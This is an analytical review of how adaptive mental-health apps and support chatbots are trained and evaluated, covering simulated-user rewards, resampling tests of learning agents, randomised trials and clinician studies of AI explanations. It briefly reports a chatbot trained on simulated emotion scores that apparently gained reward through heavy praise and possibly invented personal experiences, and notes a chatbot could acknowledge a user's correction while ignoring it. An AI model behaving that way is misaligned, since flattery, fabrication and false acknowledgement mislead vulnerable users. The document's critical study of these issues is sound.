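During training, some developers score the emotions of simulated people instead of real ones. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE, in which a language model plays someone who wants support. The character has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. A language model writes rules in advance for how the character will react to different kinds of reply. After each reply, the model predicts how the character would feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the character's next message.

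Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned this score into a reward for training a chatbot:

r = final emotion score / 100

A conversation that ends with the character's score at 70 earns a reward of 0.7. After training on 500 scenarios, the best version of the chatbot averaged 79.2 on the SAGE benchmark, up from 13.3. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent.

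They call these rewards "verifiable", a word that usually describes rewards for mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer. Here, a reader can follow the reasoning behind a change from 60 to 70, but nobody can check the 70 against an actual feeling. The model sets the character's feelings, so in a sense the score can be wrong only as a prediction of how people would feel.

DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the improvement mainly shows that the chatbot learned to please DeepSeek-V3's characters. Its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when it talked to more reserved characters, who accepted fewer of its attempts to help. A chatbot trained on the reserved characters did even worse with them, scoring 44.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that such users give a weak chatbot too little feedback to learn from. This is a problem for the method because many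 people in distress are reserved.

The trained chatbot also used much more praise and "deep empathy", a category that includes telling the user about the supporter's own experiences. The chatbot may therefore have earned part of its reward by making up experiences of its own.

### Do simulated scores match people's ratings?

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between SAGE's emotion scores and ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a relationship such as that between client and counsellor. The ratings came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than from clients. The model rated how well the characters' thoughts, which it had also written, fitted 12 statements from the questionnaire. The correlation shows that the model's outputs are consistent with one another, yet *RLVER* cites it as evidence of "psychological fidelity".

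In a smaller check, four human annotators read 100 excerpts from conversations and judged whether the user's mood should go up or down. On average they agreed with SAGE 85.3 per cent of the time and with each other 78.5 per cent. This is decent evidence that SAGE gets the direction right, at least as outsiders see it. It doesn't show whether a change should be 5 points or 30, which matters because the reward depends on the size of the change. The annotators were also judging a fictional character's feelings rather than reporting their own.

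Zhang and colleagues also had four language models play the users, and the resulting chatbot rankings were similar (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94). So the rankings don't depend heavily on which model plays the users, but all four models could share a bias.

Language models seem to share a tendency to play people who are too agreeable. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that the models' conversations were significantly more positive than human chat, with one exception. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), two peer supporters who had talked to a simulated client found it unusually cooperative or emotionally stable for someone in distress, although three peer supporters described moments when it responded convincingly.

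The most thorough comparison comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks that normally use a simulated one. The simulated customers showed less frustration than the people did and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agent more highly. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated the overall score by 18 per cent of the rating scale. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for one group of people measured against another. The size of the error may be different when users are grieving rather than changing a flight, but an agent that learns from users who rarely complain will have trouble learning what upsets people.

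Two studies examine settings closer to emotional support. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) reports that people and language models agreed only moderately when ranking companion chatbots (a rank correlation of 0.545), and that the language models often gave higher scores than people did. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), support chatbots scored lower when the simulated help-seekers were more diverse, and on four of five skills the drop was larger in human experts' scores than in the automated judge's.

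Better simulators may narrow the gap. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulators' ratings with those of real users in 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Specially trained simulators matched the users better than ones that were only prompted. But none of these studies compares a simulated emotion score with a distressed person's own account of how they feel, as checking a reward like RLVER's would require.

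### Learning from reactions

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Listening to the Echo*, argue that a person's reaction to a reply is a better guide than an expert's list of criteria. A reply such as "That must be really hard" can satisfy the experts and leave the person cold. Their method, Reaction Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), works as follows:

1. The chatbot writes four candidate replies to a recorded conversation.
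2. A simulated user reacts to each one.
3. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, reads all four replies and reactions, ranks them, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and writes a criticism of each.
4. Training makes replies with above-average scores more likely.
5. The chatbot rereads its worst reply alongside the reaction and the criticism. Training then moves its ordinary behaviour towards what it would have written with that information.

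In step 4, the size of the push depends on how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the average of the four. If the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the best reply gets +1.37. If they are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the best reply still gets +1.34, although all four went badly. The explanation "People react well to this kind of reply" could therefore be false even about the simulated user, who may only have disliked it less than the other three replies.

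The argument for using reactions is strongest when they come from real people, but here they come from a simulated user. Its prompt even includes the line "Your reaction indicates whether the support was effective". Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how much the results depend on the choice of simulator.

The measured effect on mood was also tiny. GPT-4o played the seekers and rated mood improvement from 1 to 5. For the three trained language models, the rating rose from 1.21 to 1.26, from 1.62 to 1.73 and from 2.00 to 2.05. With expert criteria in place of reactions, the first model scored 1.28, so reactions gave no advantage on the measure closest to the method's purpose. The overall rating favoured reactions, by 2.27 to 2.18. Three master's students compared replies in 50 simulated dialogues and preferred the full method to the one without reactions in 46 per cent of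 cases, but they agreed only moderately with one another.

### Asking the person

The simplest way to check a claim about someone's feelings is to ask them. The app should ask "How are you feeling, from 1 to 9?" before it reveals its own estimate, because a question like "You seem tense, is that right?" encourages people to say yes, particularly if they are in acute distress.

The app also has to ask on some days without an alarm, because questions after alarms can uncover the 90 false alarms in the example but not the 20 distressed days that the detector missed. Suppose the app asks after half of the alarms and on a tenth of the other days, chosen at random. That makes 168 questions in 1,000 days, or about one every six days for each person. The 85 answers after alarms would show that roughly half the alarms were false. The 83 answers from other days would probably include only two missed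 cases, far too few to tell whether the detector misses distress more often in some groups than in others.

### Letting the person correct the state

A button for correcting the reading is less intrusive, but it measures errors poorly because people who don't press it may not agree with the reading. If users correct one false alarm in ten, the 90 false alarms produce nine corrections. The developer might then report that 5 per cent of alarms were wrong, when the true figure is 53 per cent.

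A correction is useful mainly because the agent can act on it. In the three-message example, if someone who slept badly corrects yesterday's mood reading from low to not low, the policy should withdraw the breathing exercise and send nothing. The app should record the original reading, the correction, and the policy's choices before and after the correction.

If the choice stays the same after a correction, another fact may have led to the same action, or the correction may never have reached the policy. A chatbot can write "Thanks for telling me" and keep using the old state. A tester can distinguish the two cases by running a stored copy of the policy on the corrected state.

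The system also has to update everything that depends on the old value, including the weekly average and the data the agent learns from. The auditor still needs the original reading to count errors. Nobody can manually edit an embedding like the one in Keerthana and Gupta's design, so developers would have to add a separate input that overrides it.

People sometimes change a correct emotion reading because they are embarrassed or don't want help. When the app is choosing between a breathing exercise and no message, it can accept the change. But if someone has written that they can't go on and then changes the reading to "fine", a separate safety check should still respond to what they wrote.

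### When is a question worth the bother?

StayWell's participants already had to answer one question a day. Each additional question gives people another reason to ignore the app or tap any digit to dismiss it. If those who feel worst stop answering first, the replies will overstate or understate the detector's accuracy for the people who matter most.

The agent's own predictions give a rough estimate of how much asking the person would help. Suppose the example agent learns about low mood from the detector instead of a rating, and the detector raises an alarm after a short night. The chance that the person is actually low is 47 per cent, assuming that the short night doesn't change it. Averaged over the person being low or not, the predicted mood is 4.11 with the breathing exercise and 4.03 with no message. If the agent asked first, it could send the exercise only to people who are low,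 and the average would be 4.22. Asking would therefore raise the predicted mood by 0.11 points on a nine-point scale, less the effect of any annoyance it causes.

If the app doesn't ask, the exercise is still the better choice, even though the alarm is probably false. It gains 0.4 points if the person is low and loses only 0.2 if they aren't. The app could explain this as "Your message may have meant a hard day, so here is an exercise in case it's useful", which is true either way and needs no reply. If the agent is deciding whether to alert a clinician, a wrong reading could do much more harm, and asking is easier to justify.

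## Does the chosen action help the person as the explanation says?

"It tends to help you" is a causal claim because it compares how the person feels after the message with how they would have felt on the same mornings without it.

In the framework that Švihrová and colleagues describe, the effect of the breathing exercise on one morning is the difference between two potential outcomes:

effect = Y(exercise) − Y(no message)

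The app only ever records one of the two, so "tends to" has to refer to an average over many mornings.

A person's improvement after a message is poor evidence that the message helped. Suppose someone rates yesterday a 3, sleeps normally, gets the exercise and rates today a 4.4. According to the formulas in the three-message example, they would have rated today a 4.0 with no message, so the exercise accounts for only 0.4 of the 1.4-point rise. If an agent sends the exercise mainly after low days, people will usually feel better afterwards, because low days tend to be followed by better ones.

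### Why the agent's own forecast can't confirm the claim

The agent makes a fairer comparison, between otherwise similar mornings with and without the exercise. But its forecast comes from the same few ratings that led it to prefer the exercise, so the forecast can't serve as a separate check.

The agent also picks the option that looks best, and an option can look best partly by luck. Suppose seven kinds of message are equally good for someone, and an agent divides 60 days evenly among them, or about 8.6 days each. If the person's daily ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, each message's average rating will typically be off by about 0.5 points. The highest of the seven averages will then be about 0.7 points too high, on average. The agent would report a clear favourite with a sizeable benefit, and the explanation would faithfully describe that preference, even though all seven messages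 are equally good.

Later data may not correct the mistake if the agent rarely retries options that did badly at first.

More ratings would help, but collecting enough from one person would take well over a year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, with the same variation in ratings, the app would need about 220 mornings with the exercise and 220 without it. With 60 days and seven options, one person's data could reliably reveal only differences of about two points or more on the nine-point scale. Švihrová and colleagues describe N-of-1 analysis, which estimates an effect from one person's repeated measurements, and researchers can combine many such analyses into an estimate for a population.

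### Rerunning the agent in a world without the effect

Ghosh and colleagues ask a more modest question, using a resampling test to check whether the agent's apparent discovery about each person could be a product of its own random choices.

1. They score the pattern. For example, the score might be the share of days on which the agent's forecast favoured sending a message. A score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 counts as a pattern worth investigating.
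2. They fit a model of the person's responses to the real data.
3. They set the effect of the message to zero in that model and leave the rest alone, including the ups and downs that the model couldn't explain.
4. They restart the agent from its original settings in this simulated world. It makes new random choices, sees simulated results and updates its forecasts.
5. They repeat this 500 times and count how often the score is at least as extreme as the real one.

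In the message example, suppose the forecast favoured the exercise on 57 of 60 days, a score of 0.95. If 60 of the 500 simulated runs score at least 0.95, an agent would score this high 12 per cent of the time even if the exercise were useless. If only 5 runs do, the figure is 1 per cent, and chance is a much less likely explanation.

Long runs of only positive or only negative forecasts are common even when the action has no effect, because forecasts on neighbouring days use nearly the same data. On day 31, for example, the agent has only one more rating than it had on day 30. A lucky first week can therefore keep the forecast positive for a long time, and a graph of those forecasts looks like steady confirmation that the action helps.

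To test whether a feature of the state matters, Ghosh and colleagues remove only that feature's influence on the effect. For instance, they could ask whether the agent would still have appeared to learn that messages work better at home if location made no difference.

### What the test found in HeartSteps

Ghosh and colleagues analysed HeartSteps, a physical activity trial of 91 people with stage 1 hypertension. The agent's reward was based on the number of steps a person took in the 30 minutes after each decision whether to send a suggestion. Their analysis used each person's first 90 days with the app and excluded people with too few usable days, which left 63 for the main question.

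| Apparent pattern | People who showed it | Simulated trials without the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast nearly always on one side, for or against | 18 of 63 | About 20% had a more extreme count |
| Forecast nearly always for sending | 17 of 63 | None had as many |
| Forecast nearly always against sending | 1 of 63 | All had more |
| Forecast depends on variation in step counts | 39 of 60 | None had as many |
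| Forecast depends on location | 7 of 12 | None had as many |
| Forecast depends on engagement with the app | 4 of 43 | Nearly all had at least as many |

*Results from Ghosh and colleagues, based on 500 simulated trials for each question.*

The first row is discouraging. The agent appeared to have learned what suited 18 people, but when trials were simulated with no effect, about one in five produced a more extreme count.

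The next two rows are more favourable. In the real trial, 17 of the 18 people had forecasts that favoured sending, and no simulated trial had as many. The simulated trials reached high totals by including people whose forecasts favoured not sending. A likely reason is that the HeartSteps agent favoured a suggestion only if its predicted benefit exceeded a threshold, which represented the later harm of sending too many. The predicted benefit of a useless suggestion would often fall below that threshold. Adding the two directions together therefore hid the evidence that suggestions helped many people. The one-sided results also held when Ghosh and colleagues moved their cut-offs slightly, while the combined result changed a lot.

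They then checked the 18 people one at a time. For 13 of them, hardly any of the runs simulated for that person looked as extreme as the real one. For the other five, chance remained a plausible explanation. If an app had told all 18 "suggestions tend to help you", 13 of those statements would have had some support, but users couldn't have told from the wording whether theirs was one of them. Even 13 may be slightly too high, because about three of 63 people would pass a 5 per cent test by luck if nobody had responded to the suggestions.

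The feature results are relevant to explanations that cite the person's current circumstances. Variation describes whether the person's step count at that time of day had changed more than usual over the past week, and location describes whether they were at home, at work or elsewhere. Both seemed to affect how much a suggestion helped. Engagement, based on how many of the app's screens the person had opened the day before, did not seem to, though the designers had expected it to. The explanation "We sent this now because you haven't opened the app much, and that's when suggestions help you" could therefore accurately describe the agent's calculation without good evidence that suggestions help the person more at those times.

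Individual graphs can be very persuasive. For one person, the agent's forecasts were higher on every usable day when step counts had been steady than when they had been variable, and only one of 500 simulated runs matched that. Ghosh and colleagues also print two of this person's simulated runs, picked at random. They describe one as unremarkable, but its score of 0.088 passes their own cut-off of 0.1. Someone who saw only that graph could easily have believed in a pattern that the simulation had excluded.

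Ghosh and colleagues call their method exploratory and describe its limits. The test assumes that a linear model describes people's responses correctly, and it keeps most features at their recorded values even though earlier suggestions may have influenced them. A pass means that the agent's random choices are unlikely to have produced the pattern. It doesn't show how much a person gained or whether their blood pressure fell.

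It would also be harder to check whether an action improves mood than whether it increases steps. A HeartSteps participant could provide data on up to 450 decisions between two options, each followed by a sensor reading, while a StayWell participant provided data on about 60 decisions among seven options, each followed by an optional rating.

### Later uses outside physical activity

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied a resampling analysis to Oralytics, an app that prompts dental patients to brush their teeth. Seventy-nine people took part for 70 days each, and 72 had usable data. Each person provided so little data that Oralytics learned one model from everyone's. Any explanation based on that model could only refer to the participants as a group.

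The closest work on substance use is MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. Its agent decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, and some prompts offered ways to reduce negative feelings. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), 122 people used it for 30 days each between March and May 2024, and all of them got the same programme. Without a comparison group, the trial could not show whether any fall in cannabis use would have happened anyway. If the agent chose partly at random, its choices could still reveal the prompts' short-term effects. *reBandit* (2024), which presents the MiWaves algorithm, lists analysis after the study among its design requirements. The algorithm also uses data from other participants while adjusting to each person, a compromise between the StayWell and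 Oralytics approaches. A resampling test of MiWaves would be a useful step towards testing agents in emotional settings.

### StayWell: a trial with symptoms as the outcome

The StayWell trial is the most direct evidence on whether the chosen action helps, because it compared an agent's choices with random ones in people reporting depression and anxiety. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through social media and a clinical trials website and randomly assigned them to three arms. In the adaptive arm, a separate linear model for each person chose the type of tip to send each day and when to send it. In the random arm, both were picked at random. People in the control arm got no tips, only the daily question about their mood and the messages that went with it.

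| | Adaptive | Random | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the final sample | 378 | 377 | 366 |
| Average fall in PHQ-8 (depression) | 3.14 | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Average fall in GAD-7 (anxiety) | 2.94 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| Mood questions answered | 74% | 76% | 81% |

*Results from Arévalo Avalos and colleagues. Symptom results cover the 949 people who completed the final survey.*

Symptoms fell most in the adaptive arm, but the differences between arms weren't statistically significant (p = 0.234 for depression and 0.053 for anxiety). The published averages and standard deviations imply that depression fell 0.5 points more in the adaptive arm than in the control arm on the PHQ-8, which runs from 0 to 24 (95 per cent interval about −0.3 to 1.2). A large average benefit for depression is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

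The comparison with the control arm matters most for an explanation. "I sent you this tip because it tends to help you" implies that the person does better with the tip than without it, but people who got no tips improved about as much as people who did.

The improvement in all three arms doesn't show that the programme worked, either. Depression scores fell by 25 per cent overall and anxiety scores by 24 per cent, and Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that tracking one's mood may itself be an effective treatment. But people often join such a programme when they feel unusually bad, and many would have improved in two months without it. Depression scores fell by 29 per cent among people who began with a score of 10 or more and by 8 per cent among the rest. This difference could reflect a real benefit for people with worse symptoms or high scores drifting back towards normal, and telling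 these apart would require an arm with no mood questions.

### The result for people with milder symptoms

Once they had the main results, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues looked separately at people with milder and more severe symptoms. Among the 403 people with a PHQ-8 score below 10, depression fell by 1.18 points more in the adaptive arm than in the random arm (p = 0.028). They found no significant difference between arms among people with more severe depression, or among people with either milder or more severe anxiety.

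This evidence is too weak for an app to tell mildly depressed users that its choices help people like them. With four such comparisons, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is about 19 per cent if they are independent. According to the paper's discussion, the adaptive arm did better than both other arms in this group, but the reported test shows a difference only from the random arm. Average depression in the whole group fell by just 0.47 points. If the three arms were about equal in size and the control arm's improvement was between the other two, people who got random tips hardly improved. The result could then mean that badly chosen tips do less good than none, and it wouldn't show that well-chosen tips do more good than a simple question about mood. A new trial that recruited people with mild symptoms and planned this comparison in advance could settle whether the adaptive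 choices help them.

### Missing ratings can look like a benefit

People in the control arm answered more of the mood questions than people in either other arm, although Arévalo Avalos and colleagues had expected people in the adaptive arm to answer the most. Tips may have made the programme feel more like a chore. People who got automatic feedback after every rating also answered slightly less often than those who got it a third of the time (76 versus 80 per cent).

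An agent that learns from ratings learns only from the days when people reply. Suppose a tip has no effect on someone who would rate half their days 6 and the other half 4. Without a tip, they always reply, and their ratings average 5.0. After a tip, they reply on every good day but ignore half the rating requests on bad days, because a cheerful suggestion annoyed them. The ratings they send then average (6 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 5.33. The tip appears to raise ratings by a third of a point, and the agent may cite that gain to explain its next tip.

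Nobody has shown that StayWell's participants behaved this way. A developer could check for the problem by comparing how often people reply after each kind of message, and should be suspicious of any message that lowers the reply rate, even if it is rated highly.

### Had the agent learned anything about each person?

If StayWell's agent had found a favourite kind of tip for many people, they should have received a lot of it, but they didn't. People in the adaptive arm got an average of 8.0 to 8.4 days of each option, including no message, compared with 8.1 to 8.5 in the random arm.

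The extremes are also similar in the two arms, which matters because averages could hide strong preferences that differ from person to person. In both arms, the most days anyone received a single option was 18. If each option had a one in seven chance of being chosen each day, a person would receive it on about 8 of 58 days on average, and the highest count among nearly 400 people would be around 16. An agent that had settled on somebody's favourite might have sent it on 30 days. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues write that the adaptive arm had more variability in its choices, but their figures show very little difference.

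The agent may still have learned when to send each tip. It could have sent as many distress tolerance tips as random selection would have, but concentrated them on the days when they helped. The totals can't rule this out, but a resampling test on each person's forecasts might. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues accept that the agent may not have personalised enough, and they suggest more data, a longer programme or a model that learns from everyone.

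An explanation drawn from one of these models would still have sounded personal. It would have given a reason based on the largest coefficient, such as "distress tolerance tips tend to lift your mood", but a coefficient estimated from eight or nine days of data is mostly noise.

The distress tolerance category had 33 messages, ranging from breathing exercises to advice on accepting a difficult situation, and a typical participant saw about eight of them. On most days the tip would have been new to the participant, so "this tends to help you" could only mean that good ratings had followed other messages in the same category.

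### The 97 people who got the wrong messages

Because of a coding error in the adaptive arm, 97 people didn't receive messages as the agent had chosen them, and Arévalo Avalos and colleagues removed these people from the trial. If the app had generated explanations from the model, they might have read detailed reasons for choices that never reached them. The record used to produce an explanation therefore has to include the message the phone received. Oralytics had fallback procedures for such failures. If it couldn't build a new schedule, it made each choice with a probability of 50 per cent, regardless of the person's state, and if a phone didn't download the latest schedule, it used the previous one. A truthful explanation on those days would have to mention the fault.

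The removal also affects how far the comparison between arms can be trusted. The randomisation was designed to keep the arms equal in size, but with those 97 people the adaptive arm would have had 475 participants, compared with 377 and 366 in the others. The paper doesn't explain the imbalance. The adaptive arm may have gained extra participants after the error was discovered.

The baseline data also support this. All 378 people in the adaptive arm have a recorded answer about their past use of mental health services, compared with only 142 of 377 in the random arm and 196 of 366 in the control arm. If the researchers added that question partway through, the people who remained in the adaptive arm joined later than many of those they were compared with. Randomisation would then no longer guarantee that the arms were alike, and the adaptive arm's small lead could be due to differences in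 when people joined.

### Evaluating another policy with the random arm

Analysts can also use the records from StayWell's random arm to estimate how a different policy would have performed, without sending anyone a new message. Each option had a known probability of one in seven every day, whatever the person's mood, so the records show what followed each option in all kinds of situations.

They do this by giving each recorded day a weight:

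weight = probability that the new policy takes the recorded action / probability that the trial took it

If the new policy always takes the same action in a given state, the weight is 1 ÷ (1/7) = 7 on days when the random choice matched that action and 0 on all other days. The estimated average rating is the sum of weight × rating over all days, divided by the total number of days. Each matching day counts seven times because, for each one, about six similar days went to other options.

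In an invented example, a policy sends a distress tolerance tip after low days and nothing after better ones. In 14 days of records, the random choice matches this policy twice, and the person rates those days 6 and 5. The estimate is (7 × 6 + 7 × 5) / 14 = 5.5.

The method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far from the true value. If a third day had matched, with a rating of 5, the estimate would have been 7 × 16 / 14 = 8.0. If only the first had matched, it would have been 3.0. Nearly all of this change comes from the number of matches, since the person's mood hardly differs between the cases. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of days gives 5.5 for the original two matches, 5.3 for three and 6.0 for one. These estimates vary much less, but they have a small bias when there are few matches.

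| Records used | Typical error, dividing by number of days | Typical error, dividing by total weight |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 60 days | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| StayWell's random arm, about 16,600 answered questions | 0.10 | 0.03 |

*Approximate standard errors in rating points, assuming independent daily ratings with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5.*

The second row is somewhat optimistic, since one person's ratings resemble each other and unanswered questions could bias the result. Still, the random arm should be large enough to test an explanation about people in general. If 40 per cent of days follow a low day, the arm contains about 950 answered questions for each option after low days. The standard error of a comparison between a tip and no message would be around 0.07 points, so a true gain of 0.4 would be easy to detect. One participant has only three or four such days per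 option, so the records that could confirm "it tends to help people after a low day" provide almost no evidence for or against the same claim about "you".

Arévalo Avalos and colleagues don't report this analysis for the trial, but they report that in an earlier version of the programme, mood ratings rose during the first two or three weeks and then held steady. This happened regardless of the type of message, and even when people got no messages, which is a reason to doubt that the choice of category affects mood much.

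Weighting becomes impractical when the outcome depends on a long series of choices. The random choices match a given policy three days in a row only once in 343 (7 × 7 × 7) attempts, and seven days in a row once in more than 800,000. The final PHQ-8 score follows 60 days of choices, and nobody in the random arm would have received the new policy's choice on all of them. Researchers can therefore use the records to test a policy's effect on the next rating, but they would need a trial of the policy itself to show that it reduces depression.

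Other designs keep the weights smaller. HeartSteps held the probability of a suggestion between 20 and 80 per cent once its agent took over, so no single decision could get a weight above 5. Analysts can also combine weighting with a model of the outcome, as in the doubly robust method described earlier for support conversations. Like that method, weighting fails if the agent never takes a particular action in some state, and needs a record of each action's probability when the agent chose it.

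### A trial in distressed students

Newby, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Digital Interventions for Psychological Distress*, used this kind of weighting in a trial of Australian students with at least a certain level of distress. They excluded students with high suicidal ideation and assigned each participant to one of four two-week smartphone programmes. Three offered mindfulness, physical activity and sleep advice, and the fourth was a control that asked about mood twice a day.

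The trial ran in 12 rounds. The first round divided people equally. In later rounds, a contextual bandit assigned more people to whatever had worked best so far for others with the same level of distress (mild, moderate or severe). The trial measured the outcome with the DASS-21, a validated questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, which 1,282 students completed after the programme.

| Compared with the control | Mild distress | Moderate distress | Severe distress |
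|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 0.58* | 0.45 | 0.62* |
| Mindfulness | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.53* |
| Sleep advice | 0.47* | 0.39 | 0.12 |

*Extra improvement in standard deviations, from Newby and colleagues. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.*

This supports a statement about effect better than StayWell does. A severely distressed student could truthfully be told, "We chose mindfulness because students with severe distress have improved more with it over two weeks than with mood questions alone." The statement specifies the comparison, the period and the people.

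The difference of 0.53 still describes groups rather than individual students. If improvements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the mindfulness group would improve more than one from the control group about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the programmes were equally effective. Students also knew which programme they were in and rated their own distress, so their expectations may account for some of the difference.

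None of the programmes was significantly better than the control for moderate distress (the middle column), but the estimated benefits are similar to those in the other columns. An app would be wrong to tell moderately distressed students that nothing helps people like them, because these results leave the effect uncertain rather than showing that there is none.

Some of that uncertainty comes from the bandit, which sent only 93 of the 1,282 students to the control, including just 29 with severe distress. This spared students a less helpful programme, but every comparison in the table depends on those 93. The trial also set no minimum probability for any programme, so a student who got an unlikely assignment could have a very large weight.

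The control did poorly, whereas in StayWell people who only answered mood questions did about as well as everyone else. The trials aren't directly comparable, though. Newby and colleagues compared structured programmes rather than one-line tips, and all their students had already answered daily mood questions for two weeks before the comparison began, so any benefit from the questions may have come during that time.

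The trial tested the programmes the bandit chose from. It doesn't show that a learning agent helps people more than a fixed rule, because nobody was assigned to a version without the bandit.

### Results from logs, simulations and other apps

Other reported gains provide weaker support. *RL-AMHA* presents an agent, trained on 1,200 recorded user sessions, that recommends mental health lessons and self-care activities. Its abstract reports an 18.6 per cent improvement in stress-reduction scores over a baseline but doesn't mention randomly assigning people to the different systems. The abstract also reports a rise in engagement, which isn't evidence of relief, and gives the increase from 75.2 to 88.1 per cent as 2.9 per cent, though the difference is 12.9 percentage points.

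The results described earlier for Li's coping challenges and for the student-monitoring agent of Huang, Ji and Cheng come only from simulations, as do the emotion scores that Wang, Ma and colleagues used to train a chatbot. These results could support an explanation that an action worked on simulated users, but extending that explanation to real users would require a trial.

A developer without a trial could start from research on similar apps. *Identifying what works in mental health apps* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) pooled 169 trials (41,807 participants) and coded which of 34 cognitive behavioural elements each app contained. Many elements had weak to moderate associations with improvement. The associations were strongest and most robust for desensitisation (gradual exposure to something feared), stimulus control (changing the cues that trigger a habit) and activity scheduling.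 Apps most often contained other elements, such as relaxation and mindfulness.

These are associations across trials, and apps that include activity scheduling may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how long people use them or how ill their users are. The associations also concern the content of a whole app, not single suggestions. They are a reason to include activity suggestions among an agent's options, but they are not evidence that sending a particular person a suggestion on the morning after a bad day will help more than sending nothing.

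## Does reading the explanation help the person or the clinician?

An explanation can be right about the person, the agent's choice and its effect, and still not help its reader. A clinician may follow bad advice because it comes with reasons, and a depressed person may feel worse after reading every morning that yesterday was a low day.

Reading an explanation can affect three things:

- understanding, which testers can measure by asking what the agent would have done in a different state;
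- decisions, such as whether a clinician accepts good advice and rejects bad advice, or whether a person skips an exercise that doesn't suit them;
- well-being, which includes symptoms and how people feel about themselves after reading.

A person may understand that an app sends breathing exercises after low days, do the exercises every time, and still be just as depressed two months later.

Researchers often ask instead how satisfied people are with an explanation or how much they trust the system. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found that explanations improve people's sense of understanding, but in the Ms. Pacman study that sense was a poor measure of what people had learned. The survey lists eight papers that found an increase in trust and six that couldn't confirm one. Even a clear increase would be hard to interpret, because more trust is good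 only when the advice is good. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used science and mathematics problems with known answers, which lets researchers identify trust in a wrong answer. That is harder to do when an agent chooses what to send a sad person, because there is no known right answer.

### Antidepressant choices with right and wrong advice

An older experiment tested mental health decisions directly. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians in the United States, nearly 90 per cent of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one that supposedly came from a machine learning model. The researchers had simulated all 12 recommendations. Eight were for a drug that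 a panel of five experts considered a best choice, and four were for a poor one.

The recommendations came with no explanation or with one of three kinds. The placebo explanation was only a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. The feature explanation listed four facts from the patient's history, and the third kind gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia. Clinicians scored 1 for choosing a drug the experts rated best, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

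| Explanation | Score when the recommendation was right | Score when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

*Average scores from Jacobs and colleagues. Clinicians scored 0.357 on cases without a recommendation.*

Across all the explanations, wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' average score from 0.357 to 0.299. Right ones raised it to 0.384, which wasn't a significant improvement. On these figures, a recommender has to be right about 68 per cent of the time to avoid lowering the average score, because a wrong recommendation lowers it by 0.058 and a right one raises it by 0.027. The simulated recommender was right two-thirds of the time, and clinicians scored almost exactly the same with it as without it. If they had always followed it, they would have scored 0.667.

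The lowest score, 0.262, came from wrong recommendations with feature explanations, and it was significantly below the score without a recommendation. The effect of the explanations is the difference between this score and the 0.298 for the same wrong recommendations without explanations. That difference may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345). Jacobs and colleagues write that explanations can make overreliance worse, but this comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. Their results do show that wrong recommendations misled clinicians, and they give little sign that explanations protected them.

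The clinicians' ratings barely reflected this. Their confidence was about the same whether the recommendation was right, wrong or absent, and they rated wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5). Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to give higher ratings for helpfulness.

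Clinicians may take more care with real patients than with fictional ones in an online survey. The experiment measured agreement with five experts, not patients' recovery. It also dates from 2019, before clinicians could ask a chatbot for its reasons.

### Later work with clinicians

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* later confirmed that clinicians performed substantially worse when an AI system gave incorrect recommendations. Explanations often helped clinicians trust accurate systems more and error-prone ones less, but occasionally made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Individual clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations to trust.

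*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It describes an experiment on skin conditions by Xu and colleagues, in which some explanations came from a language model. Lay participants became more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. If the same is true in mental health, an explanation may be less safe for a patient than for a psychiatrist.

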